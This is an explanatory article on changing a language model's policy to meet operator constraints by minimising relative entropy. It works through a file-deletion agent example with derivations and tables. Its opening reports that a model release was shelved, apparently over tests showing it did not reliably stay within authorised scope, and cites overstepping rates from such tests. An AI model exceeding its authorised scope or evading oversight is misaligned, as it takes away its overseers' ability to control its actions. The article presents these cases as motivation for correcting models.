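# Changing a Learned Policy to Meet Operators' Constraints by Minimum Cross-Entropy

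## What a policy, a constraint and relative entropy are

A trained language model assigns a probability to every text it could produce in reply to a prompt. The operator, the person or organisation that specifies how the model should behave, expresses that behaviour as constraints on these probabilities. Many sets of probabilities usually meet the constraints. To update the model, minimum cross-entropy updating picks the one closest to the original, as measured by relative entropy, a quantity from information theory.

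Such a method is needed when a model works well apart from one habit. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. An operator would like to correct the habit and keep everything else, but training that aims only at the correction can damage the rest. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, recall that researchers who tuned text models to maximise a reward often got poor, incoherent text that still raised the average reward, and that a common diagnosis was that the model had moved too far from the original.

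### Policies

A *policy* is a probability distribution over outputs or actions, given a prompt or situation. A chatbot's outputs are texts, while an agent (a model that can run commands and operate other software) can also take actions such as deleting a file. The *base policy*, p, is the learned policy before the update, and q is any candidate to replace it.

A language model does not store a probability for each complete text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and the probability of a whole output x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

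p(x | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(x_T | prompt, x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The last token, x_T, is a special token that ends the output. If an output has three tokens and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the output's probability is their product, 0.2. An operator can compute this product for any one output, and can draw samples from the policy, but cannot compute it for every output, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different sequences of 100 tokens. The operator therefore has to use samples to estimate the total probability of all the outputs in which the model asks for permission.

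Suppose a user tells an agent to delete some files. Under the base policy, the agent asks the user to confirm first with probability 0.10, deletes the files and logs the deletion with probability 0.30, deletes them silently with probability 0.50, and refuses with probability 0.10. Each of these acts covers many possible texts and commands, and its probability is the sum of theirs. The operator wants the agent to ask for confirmation with probability 0.50, perhaps because an agent that asked every time would be too tiresome to use.

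### Features and constraints

To use the operator's wish in a calculation, we must express it numerically. A *feature* is a function φ that gives each output a number. Here φ(x) is 1 if output x includes a request for confirmation and 0 otherwise, so the average of φ under a policy is the proportion of outputs that include such a request. Under the base policy, this is 0.10. A *constraint* is a required value, or range of values, for the average of a feature. The operator's constraint is that the average of φ under q must be 0.50.

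In the file example, a short program could probably compute φ by searching the agent's record of actions and returning 1 if a message asking the user to confirm comes before the delete command. No simple rule can check "keep to the subject" or "do not be rude", so for these operators use a classifier, a second model that labels texts. Khalifa and colleagues allow both yes-or-no labels and the graded scores that many classifiers give. Either way, the constraint applies to φ, so it controls the behaviour only as far as φ tracks it. For example, a rule that only looked for a question mark would count both "Shall I delete these?" and "Deleted. Anything else?" as asking first.

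Developers already turn behaviour into averages of this kind when they test models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the shelved model's predecessor, reports results from an OpenAI test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. Each percentage is the average of a feature that equals 1 when the model oversteps and 0 when it does not. The averages describe only the test cases, so a rate of zero does not prove that the policy gives overstepping zero probability everywhere.

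Some requirements apply to every output and others only to outputs taken together. Khalifa and colleagues illustrate the difference with a text generator that should write only about sports and mention a female character in half of its texts. They use a feature that equals 1 when a classifier judges the text to be about sports, and require it to average 1.0. Since no text can score more than 1, any text on another subject with a probability above zero would pull the average below 1.0, so every text has to comply. This is a *pointwise constraint*. The requirement about female characters is a *distributional constraint*, expressed as an average of 0.5 for a second feature. It sets a proportion over many outputs, which no single text can satisfy or break. A requirement to ask first in half of cases is also distributional, whereas "never delete silently" would be pointwise. An operator can impose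 both kinds at once, which Khalifa and colleagues call hybrid constraints. They point out that most earlier work on controlling text generators scored outputs one at a time, and argue that such techniques cannot enforce a proportion.

An operator may also require only that the agent ask *at least* half the time. *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Shore and Johnson, 1978), a US Naval Research Laboratory report on the principle behind the method, allows bounds on averages as well as exact values. If two policies satisfy a constraint of either kind, so does any weighted mixture of them, because the average of a feature under a mixture is the same mixture of the two averages. Mathematicians call a set with this property convex. Requiring the agent to ask either less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would not give a convex set, since an equal mixture of a policy that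 asks 5% of the time and one that asks 95% of the time asks 50% of the time.

An operator can require the agent to ask half the time for each prompt, or only on average over all prompts. The first requirement constrains the distribution of outputs for each prompt separately. If requests to delete photographs are as common as requests to delete tax records, an agent could meet the second by always asking about photographs and never about tax records. The file example has only one prompt, so the two requirements are the same there.

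### Relative entropy

Infinitely many policies ask first half the time, because the constraint leaves open how to divide the other half among logged deletion, silent deletion and refusal. The *minimum cross-entropy update* chooses from among them the policy with the least relative entropy to the base policy. Relative entropy, which many authors call Kullback–Leibler divergence or KL divergence, is

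KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs x. It is the average, under q, of log(q/p). That logarithm measures how strongly a given output favours the hypothesis that it came from q over the hypothesis that it came from p: it is positive for an output more likely under q and negative for one more likely under p. Relative entropy is thus the average evidence per output available to an observer who watches the new policy at work and tries to tell it from the old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, as here, its unit is the nat.

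Suppose the operator moves 0.40 of probability from silent deletion to asking. Logged deletion and refusal keep their old probabilities and contribute nothing to the relative entropy, since log 1 = 0. Asking contributes 0.50 × log(0.50/0.10) = 0.80, and silent deletion contributes 0.10 × log(0.10/0.50) = −0.16, for a total of 0.64 nats. The table compares this policy with the base policy and two other ways of meeting the constraint. Its last column gives a different quantity, the average of −log p under q, which is relevant to the method's name.

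| Policy | Asks first | Deletes and logs | Deletes silently | Refuses | KL(q‖p) | Average of −log p under q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Takes 0.40 from silent deletion | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.81 |
| Splits the other half evenly | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 1.85 |
| Puts the other half on silent deletion | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.50 |

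The minimum cross-entropy update, which differs from all of these, multiplies each base probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to sum to 1. The resulting policy has a relative entropy of about 0.51 nats, the lowest possible under the constraint.

By this measure, the even split is a slightly smaller change than taking everything from silent deletion, although an operator who worries about lost files would surely prefer the latter. Relative entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on how much harm an output does. An operator who wants fewer silent deletions as well as more questions has to add a constraint that limits silent deletions.

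Exchanging the two arguments of relative entropy can change its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For the last policy in the table, KL(q‖p) is 0.80 nats, but KL(p‖q) is infinite because the base policy logs its deletions with probability 0.30 and the new policy never does. The method uses KL(q‖p), with the new policy first, so an update can remove some outputs entirely, as a pointwise constraint often requires, while the relative entropy stays finite. An update cannot introduce outputs that the base policy could never produce, because KL(q‖p) is infinite whenever q gives some probability to an output to which p gives none.

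Authors often label the two orders "forward" and "reverse", but they use the labels inconsistently. Khalifa and colleagues twice compare a new distribution, placed first, with the original model, placed second. They call the divergence "forward" when the new distribution is their ideal one and "reverse" when it is their trained network. Writing out both arguments, as in KL(q‖p), makes the order clear.

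### Two meanings of "cross-entropy"

The name of the method causes a more serious confusion. Shore and Johnson use "cross-entropy" for KL(q‖p) itself, a usage they credit to the statistician I. J. Good, and they list "directed divergence", "expected weight of evidence" and "relative entropy" as other names for the same quantity. The older sense survives: Abbas, Cadenbach and colleagues, in *A Kullback–Leibler View of Maximum Entropy and Maximum Log-Probability Methods*, likewise describe the minimum cross-entropy principle as choosing the distribution that minimises Kullback–Leibler divergence under the given constraints. In machine learning, however, "cross-entropy" nearly always means

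H(q, p) = −Σ q(x) log p(x),

the average of −log p under q. The two quantities differ by the entropy of q, H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x), a measure of how widely q spreads its probability:

KL(q‖p) = H(q, p) − H(q).

In ordinary training, q is the fixed distribution that supplies the examples and p is the network being adjusted. H(q) is therefore constant, so minimising cross-entropy also minimises relative entropy. In a policy update, the base policy p is fixed and q varies. H(q) then varies too, so minimising one quantity need not minimise the other.

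The file example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose that an engineer takes "cross-entropy" in its machine-learning sense and, among the policies that ask first half the time, chooses the one with the lowest average of −log p. The half that goes to asking contributes a fixed amount, so the average is lowest when the other half all goes to the act with the smallest −log p, which is the act that the base policy already favours most. That act is silent deletion, and the resulting policy is the last row of the table. Of the three policies there that meet the constraint, it has the lowest average of −log p (1.50) and the highest relative entropy (0.80). The agent would never again log a deletion or refuse a request, though nobody had asked for either change. Subtracting H(q) prevents this, because concentrating the remaining half on one act lowers the entropy of q and so raises KL(q‖p).

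### Origins of the method

Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced relative entropy in 1951. In 1957 Edwin Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that agree with the known averages. Kullback's principle of minimum discrimination information starts from an existing distribution p and minimises KL(q‖p) instead. If p is uniform over n outcomes, KL(q‖p) equals log n − H(q), so the two principles give the same answer. Someone who knew the constraint but not the base policy would therefore get the even split in the table. Imre Csiszár worked out the geometry of the minimisation in the 1970s, and Shore and Johnson then defended the principle with an argument from four consistency axioms. They were writing about inference, where p is an estimate of an unknown true distribution and a constraint is a fact learned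 about that distribution, whereas a model's operator imposes a constraint in order to make it true. In work on neural text models, Jaques and colleagues in 2017 and Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 added a penalty on the same quantity, KL divergence, to reward training to keep the trained model near the original. In 2020 Khalifa and colleagues stated the task as a constrained minimisation, used a theorem from a 2004 work by Csiszár and Paul Shields to characterise the solution, and tried the approach on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before.

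## How the updated distribution is calculated

### Exponential tilting

In the file example, the minimum cross-entropy update changes the base policy by about 0.51 nats. To calculate such an update in general, suppose that an operator requires k features φ₁, …, φ_k to have the averages μ₁, …, μ_k. The problem is to choose the probabilities q(x) that minimise KL(q‖p) while meeting these k requirements and summing to 1. The usual tool is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which attaches a number to each constraint and adds the constraints to the quantity to be minimised. Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, use it to derive the update. With multipliers λ₁, …, λ_k for the features and α for the total probability, the combined function is

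L = Σ q(x) log( q(x)/p(x) ) − Σᵢ λᵢ ( Σ q(x)φᵢ(x) − μᵢ ) − α ( Σ q(x) − 1 ).

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each q(x) is zero:

log( q(x)/p(x) ) + 1 − λ·φ(x) − α = 0,

where λ·φ(x) is short for λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λ_kφ_k(x). Solving for q(x) gives p(x) exp(λ·φ(x)) times a constant. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, that constant is 1/Z(λ), and

q(x) = p(x) exp(λ·φ(x)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ p(x) exp(λ·φ(x)).

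This operation, called *exponential tilting*, multiplies each base probability by a factor that depends only on the output's features, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A positive multiplier shifts probability toward outputs that score high on its feature, and a negative one shifts it toward outputs that score low.

In the file example, the only feature is 1 for asking and 0 for the other three acts. Tilting multiplies the weight of asking, 0.10, by e^λ and leaves the other weights, which total 0.90, unchanged. For asking to make up half of the total, its weight must also be 0.90, so e^λ = 9 and λ = ln 9, or about 2.20. Dividing the weights by their new total, 1.80, gives probabilities of 0.500 for asking, 0.167 for logged deletion, 0.278 for silent deletion and 0.056 for refusal. The relative entropy is 0.511 nats.

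Logged deletion, silent deletion and refusal remain in the ratio 3 : 5 : 1, as under the base policy. Outputs with equal features keep their relative odds because their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The same is true of different wordings of one act. If the base policy is twice as likely to write "Shall I delete these?" as "Please confirm the deletion", so is the updated policy, although both sentences are five times as likely as before.

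The method also handles graded features. Suppose that the operator scores each act for harm, with 2 for silent deletion, 1 for logged deletion, and 0 for asking or refusing. The average score under the base policy is 1.3, and the operator requires 0.8. Writing t for e^λ, the new weights are 0.10 for asking, 0.30t for logged deletion, 0.50t² for silent deletion and 0.10 for refusal, so the constraint is

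( 0.30t + 2 × 0.50t² ) / ( 0.20 + 0.30t + 0.50t² ) = 0.8.

This simplifies to 0.60t² + 0.06t − 0.16 = 0. The positive root is t ≈ 0.469, so λ is about −0.76. Each point of harm cuts an act's weight by a little more than half. Rescaling then multiplies every weight by 2.2, so logged deletion still becomes slightly more likely.

| Constraint | Asks first | Deletes and logs | Deletes silently | Refuses | KL(q‖p) |
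|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Asks first half the time | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.056 | 0.511 |
| Average harm of 0.8 | 0.222 | 0.312 | 0.244 | 0.222 | 0.191 |
| Average harm of 0.8, refusal stays at 0.10 | 0.321 | 0.358 | 0.221 | 0.100 | 0.257 |

Refusals more than double under the harm constraint alone. Asking and refusing have the same score, so the update must raise both by the same factor, even though users may find a refusal much less helpful than a question. An operator who objects can add a constraint that holds refusals at 0.10. This raises the cross-entropy by a further 0.066 nats, and the last row of the table shows the result.

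A constraint on an average over several prompts works similarly, with one multiplier for all the prompts and a separate Z for each. Suppose that requests to delete photographs and requests to delete tax records are equally common, and that the base policy asks first for 2% of the photograph requests and 18% of the tax record requests. To bring the overall rate to 50%, the update multiplies the odds of asking first by 14.9 in both cases. The agent then asks first for 23% of the photograph requests and 77% of the tax record requests.

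### Finding the multipliers

The harm constraint led to a quadratic equation, but most problems with many outputs or several features have no formula for λ. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, who adjust models of proteins, images and text, find the multipliers by maximising

g(λ) = λ·μ − log Z(λ).

This is the dual of the original problem, and it has one unknown for each constraint instead of one for each possible output.

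The slope of g with respect to λᵢ is μᵢ minus the average of φᵢ under the policy tilted by λ. At the maximum of g, all the slopes are zero, so the multipliers there make the tilted policy meet every constraint. With a single feature, the second derivative of g is minus the variance of φ under the tilted policy. A variance is never negative, so the slope of g never increases. This means g is concave, and a procedure that keeps increasing g cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. The same is true with several features, where a covariance matrix replaces the variance.

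In the file example, g(λ) = 0.5λ − log(0.9 + 0.1e^λ). At λ = 1 the tilted policy asks 23% of the time, below the 50% target, so the slope is positive and λ should rise. At λ = 3 it asks 69% of the time, so λ should fall. The maximum is at ln 9, where g is 0.511. This maximum always equals the relative entropy of the update, because under exponential tilting log(q/p) is λ·φ − log Z, and its average under q is λ·μ − log Z, which is g(λ).

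A computer can maximize g quickly with Newton's method, which sets each step to the current slope divided by the variance. For the harm constraint, the slope at λ = 0 is 0.8 − 1.3 = −0.5 and the variance is 0.61, so the first step moves λ to −0.82. The second moves it to −0.757, within 0.001 of the solution. For a language model, engineers have to estimate Z(λ) from samples.

The multiplier also measures how fast the relative entropy rises as the operator tightens a constraint. If the operator raises the required rate of asking from 0.50 to 0.51, the relative entropy rises by about 0.01 × 2.20, or 0.022 nats. For a bound such as "ask at least half the time", the multiplier is zero if the base policy already meets the bound. Otherwise the update stops at the bound, because going further would increase the relative entropy. So in the file example, "at least half" and "exactly half" give the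 same policy.

Smith and colleagues guarantee finite multipliers only when the required averages lie inside the range that policies can attain, and not at its edge.

### Conditioning and Jeffrey's rule

Pointwise constraints lie at that edge. "Never delete silently" requires a feature that equals 1 for silent deletion to average 0, the lowest value possible. As its multiplier goes to minus infinity, the weight of silent deletion shrinks towards zero, while the other acts, whose feature is 0, keep their weights. If B is the set of permitted outputs and p(B) their total probability under the base policy, the limit is

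q(x) = p(x)/p(B) for x in B, and q(x) = 0 otherwise.

The update is ordinary conditioning, so q is the distribution of the base policy's outputs given that they comply. In the file example, conditioning doubles the probabilities of the three permitted acts, to 0.20 for asking, 0.60 for logged deletion and 0.20 for refusal. The relative entropy of the update is −log p(B), which is 0.69 nats here. It would be 6.9 nats if the base policy complied with probability 0.001.

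Khalifa and colleagues obtain the same result without taking a limit. They start from Csiszár and Shields's *Information Theory and Statistics* (2004), which shows that the minimum cross-entropy update gives zero probability to any output that no policy meeting the constraints can produce. The update multiplies the probability of each remaining output by an exponential factor that depends on its feature values, then rescales. Under pointwise constraints, all the remaining outputs have the same feature values and therefore the same factor, which cancels in the rescaling.

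Giffin and Caticha recover Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs from data, in much the same way. They start with a joint distribution over an unknown quantity and an observation, and require every value of the observation except the one that occurred to have probability zero. The closest distribution that meets these constraints keeps the old conditional probabilities of the unknown quantity given that observation, as Bayes' rule prescribes. When they also require a particular average, the Bayesian answer is multiplied by an exponential factor. An operator with both pointwise and distributional constraints can likewise condition on the permitted outputs first and then apply an exponential factor to the resulting distribution.

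Sometimes an operator wants to set the proportions of several kinds of output without ruling any of them out. If the kinds form a partition, meaning that every output belongs to exactly one of them, the answer is Jeffrey's rule, which takes its name from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, state it as

P*(A) = Σᵢ P(A | Eᵢ) P*(Eᵢ),

where the Eᵢ are the parts of the partition, P and P* are the old and new probabilities, and A is any event. To apply it to a policy, the operator multiplies the probability of every output in a part by the part's new total divided by its old one. "Ask first half the time" divides outputs into those that ask and those that do not, so the rule multiplies the first group by 0.50/0.10 = 5 and the second by 0.50/0.90 = 0.56. This gives the same policy as tilting.

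According to *Information Theory and Statistics*, grouping outputs can never increase relative entropy. An observer who learns only which part each output falls in has no more evidence for telling two policies apart than one who sees the output itself. The relative entropy between any policy with the required totals and the base policy must therefore be at least the relative entropy between the new and old totals. Jeffrey's rule attains this minimum because it keeps the ratios between output probabilities within each part unchanged.

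Someone revising beliefs must judge whether anything should change within a part. Diaconis and Zabell call the rule valid when the probability of each event given each part is the same before and after the update. An operator makes a similar judgement when choosing features. If requests for confirmation are often curt, an update that only raises their frequency will produce more of them, and the same share will be curt.

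### The Pythagorean identity

Setting the derivative of L to zero identifies a candidate, but does not by itself prove that the candidate has the lowest relative entropy. Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, avoided Lagrange multipliers altogether and relied on an identity. If q is the minimum cross-entropy update under constraints that fix averages, and c is any other policy that meets them, then

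KL(c‖p) = KL(c‖q) + KL(q‖p).

The tilted policy q is closer to the base policy p than any other policy c that meets the constraints. The logarithm of c/p is the sum of log(c/q) and log(q/p). The average of the first term under c is KL(c‖q). The second term is λ·φ(x) − log Z, and its average under c is λ·μ − log Z because c meets the constraints. Its average under q is the same, because q also meets them, and that average is KL(q‖p). Therefore KL(c‖p) = KL(c‖q) + KL(q‖p), which is greater than KL(q‖p) because KL(c‖q) is positive unless c and q are identical.

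The name comes from geometry. If relative entropy is treated as squared distance, the base policy, the updated policy and any other policy that meets the constraints are like the corners of a right-angled triangle, with the right angle at the updated policy.

We can use the identity to divide the relative entropy of any policy that meets the constraints into the minimum that the constraints require and the excess above it. Consider the policy that moves 0.40 of probability from silent deletion to asking. Its relative entropy to the base policy is 0.644 nats, of which 0.511 is the minimum for any policy that asks half the time. The other 0.133 nats comes from taking the probability only from silent deletion. The policy that gives the other half entirely to silent deletion has a relative entropy of 0.805 nats, so its excess is 0.294 nats.

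The equality can fail under bounds and other convex constraints, but Csiszár proves that KL(c‖p) is at least KL(c‖q) + KL(q‖p), which is enough to show that q is the distribution closest to p that meets the constraints.

### Imposing one constraint after another

Suppose the operator first updates the policy so that the agent asks half the time, and later forbids silent deletion. The first update gives silent deletion a probability of 0.278. Conditioning on its absence divides the other probabilities by 0.722, so asking rises to 0.692, logged deletion to 0.231 and refusal to 0.077. The policy no longer meets the first constraint. Imposing both constraints together gives 0.500 for asking, 0.375 for logged deletion, 0 for silent deletion and 0.125 for refusal.

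The sequence overshoots because the first update multiplied the weight of asking by 9 to balance all the other acts, including silent deletion. Once silent deletion is gone, a factor of 4 is enough, but the policy still includes the factor of 9. Reversing the order avoids the overshoot. Conditioning gives asking a probability of 0.20, and the second update raises this to 0.50 with a factor of 4. Silent deletion stays excluded because tilting cannot restore an output with zero probability. Giffin and Caticha note the same exception for data and averages, where imposing the data first gives the joint answer.

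Whether the sequential result is a mistake depends on what the operator meant. Giffin and Caticha give the example of a factory whose loaded dice land on two, on average, twice as often as on five. Sequential updating is correct for a customer who buys one die and tosses it many times, because the tosses measure that particular die and should override the factory average. An engineer who tosses randomly chosen dice to learn about the whole factory should impose the average and the data together, since both describe the factory. Operators are usually in the engineer's position. An operator who newly prohibits silent deletion still wants questions in half of cases, so the two constraints belong in one calculation.

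The calculation for new constraints can start from the already updated policy, as long as it includes the old constraints too. Csiszár proved that this gives the same result as starting from the base policy, provided that the Pythagorean identity holds for the old constraints. Khalifa and colleagues rely on this property to add constraints to a language model incrementally. They also write that the old multipliers carry over directly, but in the file example they do not. Making the agent ask half the time requires a factor of 9 on asking, which falls to 5 if silent deletion must also have a probability of 0.10. The old multipliers can still serve as a first guess.

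### Cycling through the constraints

Solving for all the multipliers at once can be awkward, even when each constraint on its own needs only a simple rescaling. The operator can instead impose the constraints one at a time, cycling through them repeatedly. For "never delete silently", one extra step is enough. Resetting the probability of asking from 0.692 to 0.500 gives the same result as solving for the constraints together, and the probability of silent deletion stays at zero.

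When no probability goes to zero, each step partly undoes the previous one. The table shows what happens when the operator wants a probability of 0.50 for asking and 0.10 for silent deletion.

| Step | Asks first | Deletes and logs | Deletes silently | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1. Set asking to 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.056 |
| 2. Set silent deletion to 0.10 | 0.623 | 0.208 | 0.100 | 0.069 |
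| 3. Set asking to 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.092 |
| 4. Set silent deletion to 0.10 | 0.519 | 0.286 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 5. Set asking to 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.297 | 0.104 | 0.099 |
| 6. Set silent deletion to 0.10 | 0.502 | 0.298 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

If the operator partitions the actions into asking, silent deletion and everything else, Jeffrey's rule gives the limit directly. This limit is the policy that moves 0.40 of the probability from silent deletion to asking. It changes the original policy more than the constraint on asking alone requires, but it is the closest policy to the original that meets both constraints.

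*Information Theory and Statistics* proves that cycling through the constraints always converges to the minimum cross-entropy update if the set of outputs is finite, the constraints fix averages, and at least one policy meets them all. If c is any such policy, then by the Pythagorean identity each step reduces the relative entropy from c to the current policy by exactly the relative entropy between the new policy and the previous one. These reductions add up to at most KL(c‖p), where p is the base policy, so they must shrink towards zero. Because every round applies each constraint, the limiting policy satisfies them all. Adding up the reductions then shows that the Pythagorean identity holds between the limiting policy and the base policy, so the limiting policy is the minimum cross-entropy update.

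Plain cycling can miss the closest policy when some constraints are bounds. Suppose the operator wants the agent to ask *at least* half the time and never to delete silently. After the first two steps, the probability of asking is 0.692, which satisfies the bound, so the procedure stops. But a policy that asks exactly half the time and never deletes silently is closer to the base policy. The operator can find it by removing the factor of 9 that the bound introduced, which lowers the probability of asking to 0.20, and then applying the bound again, which raises it only to 0.50. Dykstra (1985), in *An Iterative Procedure for Obtaining I-Projections onto the Intersection of Convex Sets*, proposed a method for general convex constraints, which include bounds.

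Another method, generalised iterative scaling, adjusts for all the constraints in every step. It requires features that are never negative and that sum to 1 for each output. For the harm constraint, these can be half the harm score and 1 minus that half, with required averages of 0.4 and 0.6. At each step, the method divides each feature's required average by its current average and raises the ratio to the power of the output's value for that feature. It then multiplies the output's weight by all of these factors. Average harm falls from 1.3 to 0.96 after one step and 0.85 after two, and converges to 0.8. Newton's method converges faster, but scaling doesn't require calculating variances. The weights need not sum to 1 after each step, although they do in the limit.

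### Generating the updated policy token by token

The tilted formula gives the probability of a complete output, but a language model generates one token at a time, which requires a probability for each possible next token. Let s be the text so far, and let V(s) be the average of exp(λ·φ(x)) over the complete outputs x that the base policy might produce by continuing from s. Before the first token, V(s) equals Z.

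To find the updated probability that an output begins with s, add up q(x) over all outputs that begin this way. The sum is p(s)V(s)/Z, where p(s) is the probability that the base policy begins with s. Dividing the result for s followed by a token w by the result for s alone gives the probability of w as the next token:

q(w | s) = p(w | s) × V(sw) / V(s).

The updated policy multiplies each token's base probability by the expected value of exp(λ·φ) after that token, divided by the expected value before it. A token that makes a high-scoring output more likely gains probability even if it does not affect the score directly.

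Suppose every reply in the file example begins with "Before", as in "Before I delete these, please confirm", or with "Sure". The base policy starts with "Before" 10% of the time and asks for confirmation in 80% of those replies. It starts with "Sure" 90% of the time and asks in about 2.2% of those. Since exp(λφ) is 9 for replies that ask and 1 for the rest, V is 1.8 at the start of the reply, 7.4 after "Before", and 1.18 after "Sure". The update multiplies the probability of "Before" by 7.4/1.8, which raises it to 41%, and lowers that of "Sure" to 59%. The chance of asking rises to 97% after "Before" and 17% after "Sure", which makes it exactly 50% overall. Once the agent has asked, V no longer changes, so the rest of the reply follows the base policy.

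If the operator applied the factor of 9 only at the point where the agent asks or does not ask, the probabilities of the first word would not change. The agent would still begin with "Sure" 90% of the time and would ask in only 25% of replies.

Gagliardi and Russo (2020), in *On a probabilistic approach to synthesize control policies from example datasets*, solve a related problem for automatic controllers, with a car merging onto a highway as their example. They use the chain rule for relative entropy, which says that the relative entropy of a whole sequence equals that of the first step plus the expected relative entropy of the steps that follow. In the two-word example, 0.33 of the 0.51 nats comes from the choice of first word and the rest from what follows. This rule lets them split a control problem into one problem per time step and solve the last step first. V also follows a backward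 recursion, in which V(s) is the average of V(sw) over the possible next tokens w, weighted by the base policy. However, Gagliardi and Russo constrain each control action separately, whereas a request for confirmation is a property of the whole reply, so its effect has to pass back through every earlier token.

The recursion is exact, but it has to visit every possible continuation, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are far too many. Khalifa and colleagues point out that we can use the tilted formula to compute how much more likely one complete text is than another, but not to draw a text from the new distribution.

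Estimating V from samples also takes a lot of computation. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens, and at each position the operator tests every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary by generating 100 continuations averaging 50 tokens each. The reply would then require computing 25 billion tokens instead of 100. Testing only the 20 most likely tokens at each position would reduce this to 10 million. The estimates are also least reliable when a feature is rare. If one continuation in 10,000 has the feature, 100 samples will usually contain none, and the operator usually could not distinguish a token that makes the feature ten times more likely from one that rules it out.

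## When the update exists and is unique

Every calculation in the file example has given exactly one policy. With other constraints or base policies, there may be no closest policy, or several equally close ones.

### Consistent constraints

Constraints are *feasible* if at least one policy satisfies all of them. In the file example, suppose the operator wants the agent to ask first at least 50% of the time and to carry out the deletion, logged or silently, at least 60% of the time. A policy can easily meet either requirement alone, but none can meet both, because asking and deleting are separate acts and their probabilities would have to total at least 110%.

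Such a conflict is harder to see with many features, so it helps to treat each output's feature values as the coordinates of a point. The averages under a policy are then a weighted average of these points, so the attainable averages form their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. With one feature for asking and one for deleting, asking is the point (1, 0), both kinds of deletion are (0, 1), and refusal is (0, 0). The hull is a triangle containing every pair of proportions that add up to at most 1, so (0.5, 0.6) lies outside it.

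A program that searches for the multipliers may not report the conflict. Suppose the constraints require averages of exactly 0.5 and 0.6, and both multipliers equal a positive number t. Then λ·μ is 1.1t. Since λ·φ is at most t for every output, log Z is also at most t, so the dual g = λ·μ − log Z is at least 0.1t. The dual therefore has no maximum, and the program keeps increasing the multipliers for as long as it runs.

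A classifier that gives graded scores can make even a single constraint infeasible. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) trained a network to infer from an expert's behaviour which actions an agent should avoid. The network scores each action strictly between 0 and 1, so even a harmless action carries a small cost. A limit of exactly zero on the average cost would rule out every policy, so they set the limit to a very small positive number.

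### Behaviour the base policy never produces

For the update to exist, Csiszar requires that at least one policy meeting the constraints have finite relative entropy to the base policy. The constraints therefore must not call for outputs that the base policy never produces. If the agent in the file example had no way to message the user, no update could make it ask, and the operator would first have to give it a way to send messages.

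The network itself rarely gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Its last step is usually a softmax, which exponentiates each token's score and divides by the total, so every token gets a positive probability. Khalifa and colleagues therefore assume that the base policy gives positive probability to every sequence up to a maximum length. However, many deployed systems sample only from the most likely tokens, giving the others zero probability. An operator who uses the deployed system as the base policy may lose outputs that the network alone could produce.

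A tiny probability satisfies the condition on paper but causes practical trouble. Suppose the base policy asks with probability 10⁻¹² and the operator wants 0.5. The relative entropy of the update is

0.5 × log(0.5/10⁻¹²) + 0.5 × log(0.5/(1 − 10⁻¹²)) ≈ 13.1 nats.

Each tenfold drop in the base probability adds only 1.15 nats, but the operator then needs ten times as many samples to see one request for confirmation. At a base probability of 10⁻¹², a billion samples have about a one in a thousand chance of containing a single request. The operator also wouldn't know what these requests look like, and if most of them are garbled, most requests under the updated policy will be garbled too.

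Smith and colleagues found a practical limit at a much higher probability. In one simulation, a model's output falls into one of two clusters, and the operator wants to raise the rarer cluster's share to 0.8. Both of their training methods succeeded when that cluster's base share was as low as 0.001, a change of about 5 nats. Below that, with only 100 samples per training step, one method did not change the base policy, and whether the other succeeded depended on the random seed.

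### Convex and closed constraint sets

If the constraint set is convex, at most one policy in it can have the lowest relative entropy. If two different policies tied for the lowest, an equal mixture of them would also meet the constraints. Because relative entropy is strictly convex in its first argument, the mixture would have a lower relative entropy than either policy, which contradicts the assumption that theirs was the lowest.

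If the set of allowed policies isn't convex, two of them can tie for closest to the base policy. Suppose an agent asks first half the time, and the operator, who dislikes unpredictability, wants it to ask either at most 10% of the time or at least 90%. The closest policies, at 10% and 90%, both have a relative entropy of 0.37 nats, so the method gives no reason to prefer either. The result is also unstable, because the update would lower a base rate of 49% to 10% but raise a base rate of 51% to 90%.

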